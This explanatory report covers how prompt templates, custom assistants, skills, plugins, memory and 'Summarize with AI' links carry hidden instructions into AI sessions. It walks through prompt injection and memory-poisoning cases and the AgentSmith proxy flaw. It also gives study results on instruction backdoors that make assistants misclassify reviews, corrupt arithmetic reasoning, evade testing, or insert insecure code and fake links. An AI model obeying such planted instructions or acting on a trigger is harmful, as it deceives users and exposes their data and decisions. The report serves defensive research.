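# Third-party prompts, custom assistants and plugins as carriers of hidden instructions and bias

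## How other people's instructions enter an AI session

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that take in a text and produce a continuation of it. A person who types a question supplies only part of that text. The company that runs the model (the provider) and whoever built the application (the builder) add their own instructions. Other people's words can also enter through a prompt copied from a website, an assistant that a stranger set up and shared, or an add-on from a public catalogue. The model processes all of this text before it answers, and any part of it can change the answer.

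Most of this text is useful, since it turns a general model into a maths tutor or a booking agent. But users seldom see it, and the people who wrote it may want something users do not. The text can lead the model to favour one firm's products, treat some people worse than others, leak private data or conceal what it is doing. A *hidden instruction* is text that changes the model's behaviour and that the user does not see or would not expect. The *publisher* is whoever writes and distributes the prompt, assistant or add-on that carries it.

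### One text, several authors

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, treats a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled by source: "system" for OpenAI, "developer" for the maker of the application, "user" for the person typing, and "tool" for the output of a program. The application sets these labels, and the model cannot change them. Software then converts the messages into tokens (words or pieces of words), which the model processes as one sequence, with no separate channel for commands. A developer's rule, a remembered preference and the user's question all arrive as text, and the model has little besides the labels to tell them apart.

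The *system prompt* is the set of instructions that the provider or the builder places before the conversation. (OpenAI reserves the word "system" for its own part, but researchers commonly use the term for both.) The provider's part can include routine formatting rules. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, quoted a line from Claude Opus 4.5's system prompt that tells the model to leave out bullet points, headers and bold type when a person asks for that. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the builder's part, a system prompt that asks for healthy recipes. A user who asks what to cook then gets healthy dishes without having mentioned health.

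Suppose that a traveller, Maya, opens an assistant called Trip Helper and asks it for a hotel. The text that reaches the model might run like this, from top to bottom:

| Part of the text | Who wrote it | What it holds | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's instructions | The company that runs the model | Today's date, rules on formatting and safety | The provider |
| Builder's system prompt | The small firm behind Trip Helper | Help people plan trips; suggest Casa Norte hotels first | The firm |
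| Memory | The assistant, from Maya's earlier chats | She travels with her father, who uses a wheelchair | Maya, if she opens her settings |
| Tool description | A hotel-search company | Finds rooms by city and date; suits any question about lodging | The search company and the firm |
| Skill | A stranger who posted it in a public catalogue | Steps for comparing prices, with a small script | Anyone who looks it up; Maya does not know it is there |
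| User's message | Maya | A request for a quiet hotel in Porto under €120 a night | Maya |

Maya wrote one of the six parts. If Trip Helper recommends a Casa Norte hotel, she cannot tell whether it suits her best or whether the builder's instruction put it at the top. When the model runs the hotel search, the results also join the sequence, including descriptions that the hotels wrote. The order of the parts differs between products. When a ChatGPT conversation becomes too long for the model to process, the software drops some of it, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know which parts the model still has.

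The builder may not see every instruction either, because OpenAI can insert system messages that developers know nothing about. Neumann and colleagues point out that most contributors see only their own text, so in some supply chains nobody is well placed to know the full set of instructions. Asking the model is not a reliable way to find out, because it may have been instructed not to disclose them. Microsoft, for example, suggests to customers of its Azure OpenAI Service a system prompt under which the model declines to discuss its rules because they are "confidential and permanent".

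There are decent reasons to keep these instructions secret. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) lists protecting proprietary methods, defending against attackers and stopping users from working around safety rules. These reasons mostly serve providers and builders, though, and some researchers and governments now call for the instructions to be published.

### The forms that third-party text takes

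A *prompt template* is a prompt that one person writes for others to reuse, sometimes with blanks to fill in. The simplest kind is a paragraph on a web page for readers to copy. Companies now also offer templates for whole assistants. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes templates for finance, sales and marketing, each with suggested tools already attached.

A *custom assistant* is a general model to which a third party has given a name, instructions and often files or tools. OpenAI's version is the custom GPT, and the company is now moving organisations towards workspace agents, which it calls "an evolution of GPTs". An agent, in this sense, is a model that carries out a task over several steps, using other software. One team builds a workspace agent, and colleagues use it in ChatGPT or in the messaging service Slack. One of OpenAI's examples scores sales leads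 against a list of criteria and drafts the follow-up emails.

To do that it needs tools, and each tool needs a *tool description*, text describing what the tool does and when the model should use it. For instance, a workspace agent that files IT tickets would need a description of the ticketing system. Many such tools follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside services. The tool's code then runs on someone else's server, and whoever runs that server usually writes the description too.

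An *agent skill* is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task seems to call for it. According to *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), skills first appeared in October 2025 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and OpenAI's and Google's coding agents support them too. OpenAI's templates for workspace agents also include skills. Unlike a connected service, a skill runs its scripts on the user's own computer, with whatever access the user has.

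A *plugin* is an installable package that adds one or more instructions, tools or connected services to an assistant. The site menu on Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* lists a marketplace for Claude plugins beside skills and connectors (links to outside services). A *registry* is a public catalogue, run by a company or by volunteers, from which users install skills, plugins or tools. Liu and colleagues studied two community registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which together indexed 98,380 skills in January 2026, mostly gathered by crawling public code repositories.

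*Memory* consists of the facts and preferences that an assistant stores and reuses in later conversations. Workspace agents have it, and the same Anthropic menu has a link for importing memories into Claude. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported that OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec has a new subsection on how models should use memories and other context to work out what people want. Third-party text that gets into memory in one session comes back in later ones, when the user may have forgotten the page or prompt it came from.

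### Who outranks whom

These sources sometimes contradict one another, so providers train their models to rank them. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI puts a small set of fixed "root" rules at the top, which even its own system messages cannot override. OpenAI's system-level rules and messages rank next, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and finally guidelines, which are defaults that context alone can override. Tool outputs, attached files and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one, or the later one if they rank equally.

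Anthropic's comparable scheme, set out in Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution*, names three "principals" whose instructions the model should give weight to: Anthropic, the operators who build on its platform, and users. OpenAI reorganised its own document in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged".

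The ranking is meant to let builders rely on their product. In an OpenAI example, a customer tells a car dealer's sales bot to ignore its previous instructions and sell a car for a dollar, and the bot should decline. The ranking is also meant to keep outsiders from giving orders. Neumann and colleagues reproduce an illustration in which an assistant looks up a basketball score and one of the search results contains an instruction to email the user's conversation history to a stranger. Search results rank lowest, so the model should report the score and do nothing else. If it sends the email, the instruction was a *prompt injection*, which is text from an outside source that the model obeys as if it came from someone entitled to instruct it.

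Models learn this ranking in training and can fail to follow it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, noted OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Earlier studies cited by Neumann and colleagues found that models often have trouble following complex constraints, particularly in long conversations.

Even a model that followed the ranking perfectly would not protect a user from the builder, because the builder ranks above the user. OpenAI gives the example of a shop assistant whose developer has told it not to mention other stores and to steer customers towards Acme's products. If a customer asks about a competitor's product, the Spec says the assistant should say no and offer Acme's. Few people would be shocked by this in a shop's own chatbot, but the ranking works the same way when the assistant presents itself as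 a neutral adviser. OpenAI acknowledges that users may be unaware of developer messages and may have different goals from the developer. It justifies giving builders so much room by arguing that those who impose overly restrictive rules will lose customers in an open market. That is plausible for rules that users run into, such as a recipe bot's refusal to discuss sport, but the argument is much weaker for a slant they never notice, because it gives them no reason to leave.

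Some limits bind the builder. Developers cannot override OpenAI's root rules, and Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone". Anthropic also wants Claude to tell users what it cannot help with, even when it cannot say why. An assistant can follow all of these rules and still mention one hotel chain first every time. OpenAI has also loosened one of its limits. In 2025 the duty to control and communicate side effects, such as deleted files or sent emails, was a root rule. Mowshowitz found it at user level in the 2026 text, and under OpenAI's earlier definition, users or developers can explicitly override anything at that level.

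Third-party text complicates the picture, because its rank depends on where it lands and hardly at all on who wrote it:

- A template that Maya pastes into the chat arrives as her own message and carries her authority. OpenAI foresees the danger and wants the model to ask for confirmation when pasted text contains an instruction that she may not have read.
- A custom GPT's maker counts as a developer in the 2025 Spec, above the person who opens it. Neumann and colleagues describe such instructions as sitting at the lowest level of the hierarchy. For someone using a stranger's assistant, OpenAI's own classification is the more relevant one.
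- Tool documentation goes into a system or developer message, so a sentence from an outside company can end up among the builder's own instructions.
- Files that a coding agent finds in a project have no authority by default, but OpenAI expects the agent to follow the project's standard instruction files, on the view that the user has implicitly delegated authority to them. An installed skill would seem to benefit from the same reasoning.

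### How a session goes wrong

Sometimes the publisher means harm. Liu and colleagues found a skill presented as a calculator whose script opened a connection that gave the attacker control of the user's machine. The harmful part can also be an instruction in plain language, such as an order to recommend a product without saying why. To avoid detection, a publisher can use an *instruction backdoor*, a hidden instruction that takes effect only when a chosen trigger appears in the input. Anyone who tries the assistant without the trigger sees normal behaviour.

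Other cases involve no bad intent. Someone writes a template for one purpose, and other people copy it along with its unchecked assumptions. OpenAI encourages teams to duplicate workspace agents for new workflows. This saves effort, but it also copies the criteria an agent uses to score sales leads. If the first team marked down small towns or unusual email addresses for some local reason, the next team inherits the penalty, perhaps without ever reading the instruction. Neumann and colleagues worry in particular about statements of audience, such as telling the model that it is talking to a child, because builders add them to make answers more useful and may unintentionally disadvantage some groups. Testing might catch this, but Neumann and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that even the companies that develop models rarely report systematic evaluations of their own system prompts.

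A third party can also tamper with an honest publisher's text. OpenAI gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant to follow the security instructions on the company's internal wiki, after an attacker has altered the page to include an instruction to switch off two-factor authentication. In real incidents, outsiders can find it hard to tell tampering from a publisher's own careless edit. According to Neumann and colleagues, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, adopted racist personas in July 2025, xAI blamed "unauthorized changes" to the system prompt. But the public record of edits that they reproduce shows that xAI also made official changes that week. On 9 July it removed a line welcoming politically incorrect claims, and on 12 July it added a similar one.

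OpenAI's 2026 list of risks, as Mowshowitz summarises it, covers third-party manipulation, harmful instructions from users or developers, and failures of the model itself. The copied template does not fit neatly into any of these categories, because its author meant well, nobody altered it, and the model followed its instructions.

The damage is of two broad kinds. Harm to security means the loss of data, money or control of a machine, such as stolen passwords, files sent to a stranger or commands the user never approved. Harm to fairness means unequal treatment or skewed advice. Neumann and colleagues divide the bias behind unequal treatment into representational bias, where outputs repeat stereotypes about a group, and allocative bias, where a group gets a smaller share of something such as aid or medical care. They tested for both by moving demographic details between the system prompt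 and the user's message. Advice can also be skewed without involving any group, as with Maya's hotel.

A dishonest publisher may want passwords or sales, and even a well-meant template can expose private files or carry a prejudice. But data theft and biased advice leave different evidence. A stolen password has to be sent somewhere, so Liu and colleagues could catch thieves by planting fake credentials on test machines and tracking where they went. Biased advice leaves no such trail in a single session. Maya gets a real hotel at a fair price, and the bias would show only if someone compared her answer with those of many other travellers or read the system prompt.

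## "Summarize with AI" buttons and shared prompt libraries

In February 2026, security researchers at Microsoft reported that companies were putting instructions to AI assistants in the links behind website buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary of the page and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. This instruction can be read in the link's address, though the slanted answers it leads to may show no sign of it. Microsoft named the practice *AI Recommendation Poisoning* and compared it to adware, unwanted software that shows advertisements on people's computers.

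### From the click to the recommendation

Most major assistants accept links that carry a prompt. The prompt follows the assistant's web address, and the assistant's site copies it into the chat box. This has honest uses, such as a recipe page offering to make a dish dairy-free.

Suppose a travel insurer called Larkfield publishes an article about flying with a wheelchair and adds a "Summarize with AI" button. Maya, who is planning a trip with her father, clicks it. Her browser opens an AI assistant, where she is already logged in, and Larkfield's prompt appears in the chat box. Some assistants wait for her to press send, while others have run such prompts immediately. Either way, the prompt counts as Maya's own message, like a template she had pasted in.

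The model writes the summary, which is all Maya wanted. But it has also received what looks like a request from her to remember Larkfield as a reliable source on travel insurance, and it may save that if memory is switched on. When Microsoft demonstrated this step with a fictitious productivity website, the assistant's stored memories listed the site as a trusted source after the click.

Three weeks later Maya starts a new conversation and asks which insurer will cover a traveller with a long-standing illness. The software supplies her stored memories along with the question, and the model treats the entry about Larkfield as one of her preferences. She has probably forgotten the article by now, and if the model puts Larkfield first, she sees a sensible recommendation tailored to her circumstances.

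Unlike an ordinary slanted prompt, an instruction planted in an assistant's memory persists. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026), a paper on planting bias in assistants, explains that software supplies memory to the model as trusted context, so a bad entry affects every request that recalls it for as long as the entry exists. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks of this kind, traced two examples. In one, researchers planted an instruction about email during the first session of an agent that used the memory system Letta. The instruction was still first in the memory supplied before session 20, because Letta always shows the model that part of its memory. In the other, planted text got through even though the system, Memora, fetches only the entries that seem relevant, which ought to be safer. Memora's search returned 12 facts and then added seven past episodes linked to them. The planted text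 came in with the episodes, through a link from a harmless fact.

An instruction in the link also has a higher rank than the same instruction on the page. Yesilyurt (2025), in *CiteMET Method Part 2*, a guide for marketers who want assistants to remember their sites, reported a test in which ChatGPT fetched a page containing directives and did not follow them. That fits the low rank of tool outputs, but it was one marketer's test. *MEMORY Wins All* describes earlier research in which a doctored document or web page did get an assistant to store a false fact about its user.

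### What Microsoft counted

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found about 50 distinct prompts written to plant a promotional memory, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health, law and recipe sites. Most of the published examples were instructions to treat a site as an authority on some subject. The most aggressive ones put whole passages of marketing copy into memory. One company had a web address easily mistaken for a better-known site's, and another sold security products.

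Every case involved a real business, and Microsoft found no hackers or scammers among them. It traced the trend to ready-made marketing tools, in particular CiteMET, a free package of code for adding the buttons to a website. In *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons*, Berry promotes the method as a way to "build your brand into AI memory". People who advertise this openly probably don't think of themselves as attackers. But a button from a reputable business can still be unsafe. Microsoft points out that many of these sites also had comment sections or forums, and an assistant that has come to treat the site as reliable may treat strangers' posts there as reliable too.

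Microsoft counted only attempts. It did not publish how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the entry or how often a later answer changed. Because it counted links in email, it would have missed any website button whose link nobody emailed. Thirty-one is therefore a minimum number of companies, and it can't be converted into a rate because Microsoft did not publish how many AI links it examined. Microsoft reports that all the prompts contained wording meant to make the instructions persist, such as "remember", but the searches it recommends to customers select links by those same words. If its own researchers searched that way, their method would explain the pattern.

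The AI-written summary in the OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, misreports about 50 prompts as "over 50 companies".

Later reports add cases but don't show how common the practice is. Reflectiz's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* describes two vendors with such buttons on their live websites. One sells software for managing users' consent and used its button to ask assistants to mark the company's blog as a source of expertise. The other sells web security and put its button on pages comparing it with competitors, where a reader might click in the hope of a neutral second opinion. Reflectiz sells a service that detects these links, so it stands to gain from concern about them, but it also says that most pre-filled links are benign.

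### Whether it changes the advice

Microsoft says that the effectiveness of hidden instructions varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce reported behaviour in its own assistant, Copilot. There is little other testing.

A writer for Search Engine Journal asked ChatGPT questions from an account that had never clicked one of the buttons, and the promoted site did not appear among the sources. This is evidence against the marketers' hope that many clicks will train the model to favour a site for everybody, but it does not show what happens for people who did click.

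The best figures from the marketing side come from Search Engine Land's *AI buttons*, in which Casey Markee, a consultant to food bloggers, reports on one well-known food blog. Visits from ChatGPT rose from 232 to 1,835 between one winter and the next, after the blog had added both AI buttons and written summaries. But ChatGPT use may have grown anyway, and the buttons alone did not seem to help. A recipe page with buttons and a summary gained 36% more clicks from search, while a page with only buttons lost 17%. Markee concludes that there is no evidence the buttons increase citations by AI models at scale. His figures do not cover what any assistant remembered.

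To measure the effect, a researcher would have to set up matched accounts, click the button in half of them, and ask the same questions in all of them some weeks later. Each question would have to be asked many times, because a single answer that names Larkfield first could be ordinary variation. Southern (2026), in *Microsoft: 'Summarize With AI' Buttons Used To Poison AI Recommendations*, cites a report by the marketing research firm SparkToro that AI brand recommendations already vary across nearly every query.

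The person who clicked is still likely to be affected, because memory is meant to change later answers. The size of that effect is unknown, as is the further effect on what people buy. Experimenters have studied effects on purchases by giving assistants sales instructions directly.

### What assistant makers and search companies have done

Markee defends the honest version of the button, comparing it to a bookmark because the prompt is visible, the user can edit it, and the memory affects only that user. He condemns hidden text that tells an assistant to ignore its instructions or shut out competitors. His defence holds only if the link doesn't submit the prompt automatically and the user reads it before sending. One prompt he approves of asks the assistant to summarize a cod recipe and to associate the site with expertise in quick seafood dinners. Someone who pressed a button marked "summarize"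 would have no reason to expect the second request. *Search Engine Journal* made this objection to an earlier version of the buttons, and it seems right. A label such as "Summarize and remember this site" would resolve it.

Assistant makers have mostly tried to stop prompts in links from running before the user chooses to send them. *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), by the security firm Tenable, gives the timeline of OpenAI's fix. Tenable reported in April 2025 that ChatGPT ran prompts from links as soon as the page loaded. OpenAI said on 30 April that a fix had reached everyone, but Tenable found that the problem remained six days later. On 11 July OpenAI said it had added protections against automatic sending.

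It is unclear whether ChatGPT still runs prompts from links automatically. In a forum post titled *It's Dead Jim?*, a user who had made ChatGPT his browser's search engine complained that links now only filled in the prompt box without sending the prompt. But the developer Aryan Giri tested several assistants after Microsoft's report and found, in *AI Memory Poisoning in the Wild*, that ChatGPT, Grok and Mistral's assistant still ran the prompts without warning. According to Giri, Claude left the prompt unsent and showed a warning, while Google and Microsoft had removed or restricted the feature in Gemini and Copilot. These are one person's results, and he doesn't say how many trials he ran. Reflectiz, however, lists Claude and Gemini among the assistants that run such prompts immediately. The companies may have changed the behaviour more than once, or for some users before others, as OpenAI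 did when it released its first fix to 1% of users.

AI companies had a stronger reason than biased advice to restrict these links, because attackers could also use them to steal data. Varonis' *Reprompt* showed that one click could make Copilot leak a user's information little by little. Microsoft fixed this in January 2026, and Malwarebytes' *"Reprompt" attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reported no sign that criminals had used it. Anthropic had a similar problem in Claude Desktop, its program for personal computers. According to Oasis Security's *PromptFiction*, the program now shows the user any prompt that arrives by link and doesn't run it until they press send.

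Waiting for the user to press send is a safeguard only if the chat box shows the whole prompt. Luz (2026) reported in *Claudy Day* that a link could put text into Claude's chat box that the user could not see but the model would process. A user could have read all the visible text, pressed send and unknowingly submitted instructions to search through past conversations. Anthropic has fixed that flaw.

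Even when the whole prompt is visible, it can combine a request for a summary with a request to save a memory, so a user who sends it for the summary also approves the memory. It would be better for the assistant to ask separately before saving anything that came from a link, and the question would need to name what it will save. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) illustrates why with a document containing an instruction to record a security exemption if the user answers "yes". The assistant summarises the document and asks the user a question, the user agrees, and the assistant saves the exemption to memory.

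Google and Bing, Microsoft's search engine, have rules against similar practices, but neither rule mentions summary buttons. Google counts attempts to manipulate AI answers in Google Search as spam, and can rank an offending site lower or drop it. According to PPC Land, Google added the wording about AI answers on 15 May 2026 to clarify its existing rules. These rules apply only to Google Search, so they don't cover a memory planted in someone's ChatGPT account. Search Engine Roundtable's *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines* (2024) quotes an earlier rule under which Bing may demote or delist sites whose pages attempt prompt injection on the models it uses. That rule could plausibly cover a button aimed at Copilot, if Copilot uses the same models, but is unlikely to cover one aimed at Claude.

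### Prompts from libraries, and what comes with them

Microsoft says that instructions can also get into an assistant's memory without a button, when someone persuades the user to paste in a prompt. The user can at least read the prompt and check whether it names a company or contains instructions to save something or visit an outside website. Microsoft suggests looking for phrases such as "always" and "from now on".

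This catches crude cases. A prompt for comparing insurers could avoid all of those phrases and simply give most weight to the features that Larkfield offers. To notice that, Maya would need to know the insurance market, and people often copy a prompt because they don't know the subject. A harmless-looking prompt can also direct the assistant to harmful text elsewhere. Tenable warned that a link might contain only a request to summarize a website where the attacker has placed instructions. Someone who read that prompt would see nothing wrong with it.

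LangSmith, a platform for building and testing applications based on language models, has a public library called Prompt Hub, where developers share ready-made agents as well as prompts. In June 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported a flaw in Prompt Hub that the security firm Noma Security had found and named AgentSmith. The flaw had a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. A shared agent could include a setting that sent its traffic through a server the publisher chose. Someone who adopted the agent would write to it as usual, and each message would pass through that server on its way to the model.

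Hackread's *AgentSmith Flaw in LangSmith's Prompt Hub Exposed User API Keys, Data* lists what that machine could collect, including uploaded files, voice recordings and the user's API key, a secret code that lets software use a paid AI service on the owner's account. The publisher could also tamper with the responses. Alger (2025), in *Vulnerability in Public Repository Could Enable Hijacked LLM Responses*, reports that Noma showed how the server could impersonate the model and send the user answers that the model never generated. Reading every word of such an agent's prompt might not reveal the danger, which lay in a network setting.

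LangSmith had fixed the flaw the previous November, months before it became public. Noma's work was a demonstration, so it shows what a shared agent can carry but gives little evidence of how often anyone has abused one. In May 2026 GitLab's *CVE-2026-45134* (2026), a security advisory, warned of another form of the same underlying problem in the LangSmith tools that download a shared prompt into a developer's own program. The download could include program objects and model settings as well as wording, all under a stranger's control, and earlier versions of the tools did not distinguish a stranger's prompt from a colleague's. Agent skills also include scripts, so a reader has even more to check.

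### Who will follow the advice

Microsoft tells users to hover over AI links before clicking and to treat them as cautiously as a program they might download. It also recommends reading prompts before pasting them, reviewing stored memories, deleting suspicious ones and clearing the memory from time to time.

This is reasonable advice for someone who already suspects a problem. Most people who press these buttons don't, and they get something useful from them. On the food blog that Markee studied, readers clicked 5,416 times for ingredient substitutions and 745 times for a summary. Someone looking for a substitute ingredient is unlikely to inspect the web address first, and phone users can't hover over the link to see it. Microsoft concedes that even users who suspected manipulation "wouldn't know how to check or fix it".

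Reviewing memory is also difficult. Microsoft suggests that users remove entries they do not remember creating, but the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memories from 80 people in which the system had created 96% without an explicit request from the user. By Microsoft's test, nearly all of them would look suspicious. Deletion is not dependable either. The magazine also reports that Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology found in July 2025 that deleted memories sometimes came back. Finally, Microsoft suggests asking the assistant to explain a doubtful recommendation, which may expose the planted entry but may instead produce a fluent argument for Larkfield.

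Organisations can do more. Microsoft published searches that let its business customers' security teams look through email, chat messages and clicked links for prompts with words such as "remember" or "future". Those words also appear in innocent prompts, and the searches reach back at most 30 days, while a planted memory can last far longer. People with personal accounts have no security team to run these searches. For Maya, the most important protection is an assistant that waits, shows her the whole prompt and asks before it saves a memory, even if she has never thought about the risk.

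## Custom assistants built to misbehave on a trigger

The publisher of a custom assistant can give it an instruction backdoor, which has no effect until its trigger appears. This makes it more selective than a planted memory, which can affect any later conversation that recalls it. The backdoor can be a sentence or two of ordinary language among the assistant's other instructions, so the publisher doesn't need to train a model or write code.

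Suppose Omar runs an online kitchen shop and uses a stranger's custom assistant, Review Sorter, to divide customer reviews into praise and complaints. He answers the complaints first and skims the praise when he has time. The assistant's publisher has a stake in a kettle brand, Brightwell, and has told the assistant to file every review of a Brightwell kettle as praise. It sorts reviews of other products correctly. When a customer writes that the handle of her Brightwell kettle melted, the assistant files her review as praise, and Omar may never read it. The model is working as its provider intended, because the publisher's instructions take priority over the user's.

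The evidence that this works comes from laboratory experiments. In those described below, the researchers built the backdoored assistants themselves and did not release them to the public.

### The first experiments

Earlier backdoors required tampering with a model or its training data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* that written instructions were enough. They tested Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku on classifying texts from five public datasets of film reviews, text messages, news stories, encyclopedia entries and Amazon product reviews. They measured accuracy on clean inputs and the attack's success rate, meaning the share of triggered inputs that got the publisher's chosen answer.

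They tried triggers at three levels. A word trigger was a meaningless string added to the text. A structure trigger was a sentence that opened with a subordinate clause, such as one beginning with "when". A meaning trigger was the topic of the text, as with Omar's kettles, so nobody had to alter the input. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across datasets and target answers for one strong model and one weak one.

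| Trigger | GPT-4 | Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 97–100% | 56–100% |
| Sentence structure | 85–99.5% | 38–94% |
| Meaning | 58.5–100% | 49.5–100% |

For the meaning triggers, the assistant chose between "positive" and "negative", so guessing would score 50%. The lowest GPT-4 figure therefore shows little effect. A meaning trigger works only if the model can recognise the meaning, and in that test the models had trouble telling legitimate text messages, which were the trigger, from spam.

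On inputs without the trigger, the assistants usually did about as well as honest ones. GPT-4 sorted 96.0% of film reviews correctly with honest instructions and 96.0% or 96.1% with a word backdoor. Zhang and colleagues call the effect of the word backdoors on ordinary work negligible, but some of their results show a larger effect. Claude 3's accuracy on text messages fell from 94.3% to 83.5% when the backdoor's target answer was "spam", a drop that a user who tracked its accuracy might have noticed.

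The method also worked on tasks other than sorting. When the backdoor used a trigger word to make the assistant refuse to help, all six models refused at least 99% of translation requests containing that word. On summaries, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 refused every time, while Mistral refused 27.5% of the time. The stronger models were generally easier to compromise, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to these models' greater skill at following instructions. GPT-4 followed the backdoor instruction every time, even when it was placed in a 1,084-word prompt. The researchers also added a backdoor to the published instructions of a real custom GPT, All-around Writer, and tested their private copy on 200 summaries. The backdoor worked 85% of the time, and the quality score for ordinary summaries fell only from 0.374 to 0.372.

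A word trigger works only if someone puts the word into the input. This is easy in Omar's case because strangers write the reviews, so a seller who knew the word could add it to reviews of his own products. A meaning trigger doesn't require anyone to plant a word, but the publisher has less control over when it takes effect.

### A trigger in the model's reasoning

Many models work through a problem in written steps before they answer, a method known as chain of thought. *DarkMind* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, first released in January 2025) puts the trigger in those steps. Suppose Omar asks an assistant how much he owes three customers in refunds. His question is ordinary, but the model has to add the amounts, and a hidden instruction changes how it does addition, so it gives a wrong total after several lines of tidy working.

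Guo and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3 on eight datasets: five of arithmetic problems, two of commonsense questions and one of letter puzzles. Some triggers changed the model's reasoning as soon as they appeared. With others, the model finished its reasoning, checked whether the trigger had appeared, and changed the answer if it had. The researchers measured separately how reliably the model recognised the trigger and how often the attack succeeded once activated.

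On arithmetic, the second score averaged between 71% and 88% across the five models, depending on the dataset. On commonsense questions, it was about 72% for o1 and 26% for GPT-3.5. The paper's headline figure for o1, a success rate above 93.8% across several kinds of reasoning, therefore does not hold for commonsense questions. The arithmetic scores are also hard to interpret, because for two of the three arithmetic triggers any wrong answer counted as a success, and weak models get many answers wrong anyway. Llama 3 missed 78% of the questions in one maths dataset with no backdoor, so its success rate of about 50% there with one of the triggers is almost no evidence that the backdoor worked. The results for o1 are more convincing, because it answered every sampled question correctly on two of the maths datasets without a backdoor and failed on nearly all of them once one was active.

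Guo and colleagues also built an assistant that writes programs to generate verification codes. When security-related words appeared in its reasoning, it replaced the program's secure source of random numbers with a predictable one. The program still ran and produced normal-looking codes, so a programmer who checked only whether it worked would have accepted it.

Many users start by clicking one of the example questions that a custom assistant displays, which its publisher chooses. Guo and colleagues also exploited this habit. They wrote a procedure that generates several lines of reasoning for each candidate question and prefers questions whose reasoning avoids the trigger. The trigger appeared in the reasoning for 23% of randomly chosen questions, compared with 4% of those the procedure selected. A cautious user who tried the suggested questions first would mostly have seen the assistant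 behave well.

### Coding assistants in 2026

By August 2026, researchers had automated the writing of backdoors. In *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) had one model draft the instructions and used the target model to test whether they looked suspicious, whether ordinary work still went well and whether the trigger worked. The first model then revised the draft, for up to 20 rounds. Each run cost between $0.41 and $23.21 and took at most about an hour and a half.

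The team tested Mistral Large 3, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 between December 2025 and March 2026. The providers have since released newer models. In the first task, the assistant looked for security flaws, and the backdoor made it declare flawed code safe. In the second, it wrote comments explaining code, and the backdoor inserted a link to a fake download page. In the third, it wrote new code, and the backdoor added one of two kinds of flaw. Averaged across the four models, the backdoor succeeded 93% of the time in the first task, 95% in the second, and 89% and 58% for the two kinds of flaw in the third. When the trigger appeared but the instructions contained no backdoor, the models produced the harmful output at most 7.5% of the time, so the hidden instruction caused nearly all of the effect.

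The backdoored flaw-finder was also better at its ordinary job, judging 57.6% of clean samples correctly on average, against 46.3% for the version without a backdoor. Someone who compared the two assistants by their results could well have picked the backdoored one. The difference doesn't show that backdoors improve assistants, because the team's procedure also optimized the backdoored instructions for ordinary performance, while the other version's instructions were generic, and the whole task used only 47 pieces of code.

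### Why trying an assistant out proves little

If a share p of ordinary inputs contains the trigger, the probability that n independent, randomly chosen tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If one review in a thousand is about a Brightwell kettle and Omar tries 500 random reviews, there is about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) that none of them is about the kettle.

| Share of inputs with the trigger | 20 tests all miss | 500 tests all miss | 3,000 tests all miss |
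|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 0.7% | Under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 61% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 95% | 74% |

A tester needs roughly 3/p tests to bring the chance of missing the trigger down to 5%, which is 3,000 tests for a trigger that appears once in a thousand inputs. Few people would run that many before using a free assistant. But the publisher can expect the trigger to come up often across all users. If shops put 100,000 reviews a month through Review Sorter, about 100 will be about the kettle.

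The calculation also assumes that Omar notices the misfiled review. Even a GPT-4 assistant with no hidden instruction got 4% of film reviews wrong in Zhang and colleagues' tests, so one misfiled complaint looks like an ordinary mistake. If he would notice the problem only half the time, the chance that 500 tests reveal nothing rises from 61% to 78%. He would do better to test pairs of complaints that differ only in the brand name, but he would have to suspect the brand first.

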